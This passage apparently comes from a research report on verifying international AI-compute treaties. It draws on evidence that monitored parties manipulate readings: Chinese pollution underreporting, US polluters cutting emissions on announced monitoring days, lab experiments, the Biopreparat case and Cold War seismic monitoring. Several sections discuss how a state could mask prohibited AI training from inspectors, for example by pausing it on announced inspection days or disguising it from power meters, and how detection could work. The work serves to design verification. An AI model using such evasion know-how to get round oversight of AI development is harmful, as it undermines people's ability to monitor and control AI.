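Outside the laboratory, researchers need a second measurement that the suspected manipulator didn't control. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, had one for Chinese air pollution. Local officials' promotions depended partly on meeting pollution targets, and their own bureaus collected the data and sent it to the central government. They could leave out very polluted hours or report a lower number. Then the government connected the monitors to a system that sent readings to Beijing in real time.

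The study compared reports from just before and just after this change in 123 cities with 654 monitoring stations. Reported PM10, the concentration of airborne particles up to 10 micrometers wide, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35 percent of the average after the change. The old reports had therefore been too low, because the instruments measuring PM10 were the same as before and satellite measurements showed no jump in airborne particles. True levels over the whole period before the change were an estimated 29 percent above the reported ones.

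Officials mostly manipulated PM10 readings, and the index the central government used to judge cities depended on PM10 more than 90 percent of the time. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent, and sulfur dioxide showed no significant change. Underreporting was also greater in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, where an honest report would have been most embarrassing. A measure of local corruption didn't predict it. These comparisons between cities are correlations, so they are weaker evidence than the jump in reported PM10 after automation.

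Changing a figure in a report is closer to lying in a declaration than to signal jamming. Automation made changing figures much harder, but officials still had other methods. Greenstone and colleagues mention press reports of people spraying water in front of monitors, which an accurate instrument would record as clean air. Turiel and Kaufmann's *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* compares government readings with those of American diplomatic posts in five cities from 2015 to 2017, after the automatic system had started. China has also auctioned contracts for running the stations to six equipment suppliers that operate nationally rather than locally, and *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines whether such companies stay independent as monitors.

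### Cleaner air on inspection days

In the United States, some polluters or local governments seem to have changed the pollution itself. Many monitoring sites measure particles only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution around 1,193 such sites on the other five days.

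Satellite data showed 1.6 percent less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared where a site closed, even though the official calendar continued. There was also no gap around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. An innocent cause is hard to think of, because it would have to appear every sixth day and only near monitors that check compliance with a legal limit.

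The gap was also larger when a penalty was more likely. It was over 7 percent when a county's fine-particle pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and close to zero when recent air had been good. Local governments may have helped create the gap, since they were about 10 percent more likely to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy on monitored days. Counties with many wood-products plants were especially likely to have large gaps. Unlike coal plants that run around the clock, wood-products plants run at about 60 percent of capacity and can easily shift work to another day, so they have a low *c* in the masking model.

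A gap of a few percent can matter near a threshold. If pollution at ground level were 7 percent higher on unmonitored days all year, and the true annual average were 15.8 micrograms per cubic meter, the monitor would record an average of 14.9, just under the standard of 15.

Around sites that measured one day in three, the gap was under 0.3 percent and not statistically significant. This fits the prediction that enough monitoring removes the reason to hide, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of these sites too. In 1993 the agency estimated that measuring every day instead of every sixth day would raise a site's annual cost from $21,000 to $41,000.

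The American distortion was far smaller than the Chinese one. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but one reason may be that Chinese officials only had to change a number, while people in American counties had to burn less fuel or cut less wood. Announcing inspection days under an AI treaty would encourage the American method, because a state could pause prohibited training while inspectors were watching and resume it afterwards.

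### Do observers correct for manipulation?

On average, the firms in Koch, Morgenstern and Raab's experiment corrected for the managers' effort fairly well. After eight rounds, the experimenters asked the firms what ability they would expect a manager with each possible result to have, and the answers did not differ significantly from the managers' true abilities.

But managers accepted the highest offer, which tended to come from the firm that had overestimated them most. The share of accepted offers that lost money fell from 77 percent in the first six rounds to 36 percent in the last six. A treaty could have the same problem if any one of its parties can trigger sanctions, as with snapback against Iran. The party most likely to act is the one with the most pessimistic reading of the evidence, so false accusations can be common even if the parties' average estimate is right.

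Firms improved because they learned the true ability of everyone they hired, but an inspector who decides not to accuse a state rarely finds out whether that decision was correct.

Kluger and Slezak (2018), in *Signal jamming models of fraudulent misreporting and economic prospects*, found larger departures from the theory. In their experiment, managers reported results to shareholders, who then bid for shares. The model predicts that managers exaggerate by the same amount whatever the truth is, up to the highest possible report, and that shareholders subtract exactly that amount. In practice, managers exaggerated only some of the time, and they did so more often and by more when results were poor. Shareholders corrected for exaggeration only some of the time, and they subtracted less from low reports than from high ones.

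Managers with poor results manipulated more, and so did Chinese cities with very dirty air. Both correspond to states with large programs. This is a problem for the linear treaty model, in which a state masks the same amount whether its program is large or small. The version in which states with larger programs mask more is therefore a better starting point for a treaty model.

China's experience also shows the limits of an average correction. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) reports that PM10 readings rose by an average of 28.2 micrograms across 74 cities studied individually. But the estimates for 12 cities were above 75. Some of these are probably too high by chance, though 11 of the 12 differ clearly from zero. If the central government had added 28 to every old report, the figures for those cities would still have been more than 45 micrograms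 too low, and honest cities would have looked worse than they were. An inspector who knows only the average cost of masking faces the same problem.

The public probably hadn't corrected for the false reports either. Online searches for face masks tripled after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 percent. The increases were larger in cities that had underreported. Greenstone and colleagues can't say how much of the increase came from better numbers and how much from the accompanying publicity.

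### Clustering at thresholds

Greenstone and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Chen and colleagues and by Ghanem and Zhang, that found suspicious irregularities in Chinese air data around an index value of 100, a critical threshold for the cities. Greenstone and colleagues found no clustering of PM10 readings at the thresholds in the air quality standards after monitoring was automated. Their results also suggest that officials had lowered readings far from the threshold, so the clustering had revealed only part of the problem.

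Company accounts show a similar pattern. In 1997 Burgstahler and Dichev reported that small losses were unusually rare among American companies and small profits unusually common, as one would expect if managers turned small losses into small profits. Other researchers have argued that part of this pattern comes from how such studies scale earnings and choose companies. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't prove that managers falsified anything, since a manager facing a small loss might instead cut costs or work harder to sell.

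This ambiguity is worse under a treaty. A state that wants to train as much as the treaty allows will stop just below the limit, so a cluster there may be a sign of compliance. To tell the difference, an inspector needs a measurement, like the satellite's, that shows whether the underlying activity also stopped at the limit.

Clustering also requires control over the final number. Company managers and Chinese officials could see the true figure before deciding what to report. A state that has to mask before the inspector takes a noisy reading can't aim so precisely. In the data center example, the inspector accuses at readings above 4, and the standard deviation is 2. If a violator masked until its average reading was 4, the inspector would still accuse it half the time, and only about 10 percent of its readings would fall in the half unit below the threshold. The absence of a cluster is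 therefore poor evidence that nobody is masking.

These studies do not support the strategic noise models. In China, the standard deviation of monthly PM10 readings rose by about 42 percent after automation, so the manipulated readings had been steadier than the later ones. Officials whose careers depended on looking reliably clean had no reason to add noise. A state that most inspectors trust is in a similar position, so unusually smooth readings may be a better warning sign there than erratic ones.

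### From students and officials to states

The laboratory experiments isolate the effect of incentives because the experimenters control what everyone knows. But the subjects played for small sums: the students in Koch, Morgenstern and Raab's study earned an average of about 9 to 12 euros or pounds each. A government with a secret training program would have far more at stake and expert staff to advise it, so it would probably make fewer of the simple mistakes that obscured the laboratory results.

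A state would also have less practice. The students played 12 rounds, and American counties faced about 60 monitored days a year, whereas a state may violate a treaty once and never learn how close the inspectors came to detecting it. The city officials also answered to a government that could replace their whole monitoring system and decide their promotions, neither of which an international inspector can do. The studies are therefore better evidence of the direction of states' responses than of their size.

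### A weapons program inside a civilian industry

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and, within a few years, expanded a secret weapons program under Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Some of its work was civilian, and the same fermenters and freeze-dryers can serve either purpose, so Biopreparat is a close historical match for prohibited training mixed into commercial computing.

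Western governments had one striking piece of evidence at the time, an anthrax outbreak that killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, but outsiders couldn't determine the cause of the outbreak without access to Sverdlovsk.

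Most of what the public now knows emerged later. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a much larger program than Western intelligence had thought. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Foreign researchers could then interview victims' families in Sverdlovsk, and they found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, which fits a leak into the air rather than bad meat.

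The accident had happened at a military site, so even a correct diagnosis in 1979 would not have exposed the civilian network, which came to light only through an insider. The case shows that a state can hide a large violation inside a lawful industry for years. There were no inspectors, so we can't tell from this case how well they would have done. We also can't tell whether a smaller civilian industry would have led to less cheating.

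### A treaty limit and a badly calibrated instrument

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded at distant stations. Some estimates were above the limit, and the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated it.

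The analysts relied heavily on American tests in Nevada to estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of its seismic waves. Many seismologists objected that the rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, absorbs less of the waves' energy, so an explosion there looks larger from a distance than the same explosion in Nevada. The government made some allowance for this, but the critics, who had the same seismic records, thought it was too small.

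Better evidence came in 1988, when each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site with equipment near the blast. Analysts could then compare the nearby measurements of the explosion in Kazakhstan with the distant readings, and the results supported the critics. A new protocol, in force from 1990, allowed measurements at the test sites.

A small error in accounting for the rock around an explosion can make a lawful test look like a violation. Suppose seismic magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in an explosion's size, and the rock adds 0.2 to the magnitude without the inspector knowing. The inspector will then overestimate every explosion by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or 1.85, so a test of 120 kilotons will look like 222, well above the limit of 150. More stations won't help if they all use the same formula. Even with a perfect formula, random error would put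 half the estimates above the limit for a state that always tested at exactly 150 kilotons.

In the masking models, the inspector's main worry is that the true figure is higher than the reading. Here the inspector needed to correct downward, and a general suspicion of Soviet deception would have pushed its estimates in the wrong direction. Part of the gap in the plutonium accounts at Tokai also came from a faulty calculation. An inspector monitoring AI who underestimated how much computing customers' jobs need would likewise see violations that weren't there. The 1988 experiment suggests that each side could reduce this risk by running an agreed set of jobs in its data centers, before any dispute, while the other side took measurements with its own instruments.

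### Violations that nobody found

Historians can study the Soviet weapons program because people defected and the Soviet Union collapsed. A program with loyal staff, in a state that survived, might have left no public record. Known violations are therefore a biased sample that overrepresents clumsy concealment.

Suppose there have been 20 violators, 10 bad at hiding and 10 good at it, and inspectors discover 80 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. They will find nine violators, eight of them bad at hiding. Someone who studied only those nine would conclude that violations are less than half as common as they really are, and that violators are nearly always bad at hiding.

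A second source of information, such as archives that open after a government falls, can help estimate what the first one missed. If two sources work independently and each finds nine violators, the estimated total is 9 × 9 divided by the number that both found. But if the archives also expose 80 percent of the clumsy violators and only 10 percent of the good concealers, the overlap will be about 6.5 cases on average. The estimate will then be 12 or 13 violators instead of 20, because both sources miss most of the good concealers.

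*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for an American think tank, examines four cases: Germany's violations after the First World War, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq's weapons programs and North Korea's nuclear program. The cases were limited to undisputed violations. The study concludes that authoritarian states are more likely to cheat and that deterring a determined violator may be nearly impossible.

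They acknowledge that critics could call the sample skewed, but reply that agreements nobody has violated are rare. That reply doesn't solve the problem. To show that a type of government cheats more, they would need to compare its record with those of other governments under similar treaties. And four failures of deterrence aren't enough to estimate how often deterrence works, since the cases exclude states that decided not to cheat.

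The Krasnoyarsk case is still useful because one example can disprove a general rule. When the treaty that banned such radars was signed, American officials thought such a violation very unlikely because they were almost certain to detect it. The Soviet Union built the radar anyway. According to Koch, Scheber and Guthe, it expected a response it could tolerate. The case supports Iklé's warning about detection without consequences, and anyone using a model with a fixed penalty for getting caught needs some reason to think states will impose it.

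The record of false accusations is also incomplete. Without the joint experiment of 1988, the Soviet tests might still appear in lists of probable violations. A compliant state often cannot prove that it complied, so nobody knows how many of the unresolved cases in such lists are errors.

### What researchers could test for AI computing

The evidence from other fields supports some of the models' predictions much better than others:

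| Prediction | Evidence outside AI |
|---|---|
| Manipulation rises with the reward for it | Good support from experiments and from pollution data in two countries |
| Observers correct fully for manipulation | Mixed: roughly right on average in one experiment, incomplete in another |
| Figures cluster on the safe side of a threshold | Support where people can adjust the figure after seeing it, though other explanations are possible |
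| Masking doesn't depend on the size of the violation | Evidence against it from one experiment and from Chinese cities |
| Parties deliberately add noise to readings | No support here; manipulated Chinese readings were steadier |
| More lawful cover leads to more cheating | No test; the Soviet weapons program shows only that such cover can work |
| A better sensor can lead to more masking and more cheating | No test |

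None of this evidence concerns AI computing. In recent tests of power meters and chip counters, researchers themselves disguised AI training. The tests show what resources some disguises require and how often they fail to prevent detection. They don't show whether a company or government would choose to use a disguise, because nobody in the tests gained anything by escaping detection.

A laboratory experiment could fill part of this gap fairly cheaply. Participants would run a business whose ordinary demand varied from round to round, and they could earn more by doing forbidden work on the same machines. Experimenters could change the size of the business, the price of masking and the quality of the inspector's sensor one at a time. This would directly test the last two predictions in the table, at least among students.

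Zou's method could work in real data centers if inspectors announced some monitoring periods and kept a second instrument running all the time, one that the data center's operator didn't know about or couldn't influence. Suppose monthly readings from each data center vary by 5 percent for ordinary reasons, independently of one another. A 35 percent distortion, as large as the Chinese one, would be obvious after one announced month and one unannounced month. Inspectors would need about 150 months of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.6 percent distortion at the usual 5 percent significance level. With ten data centers, that would take around two and a half years.
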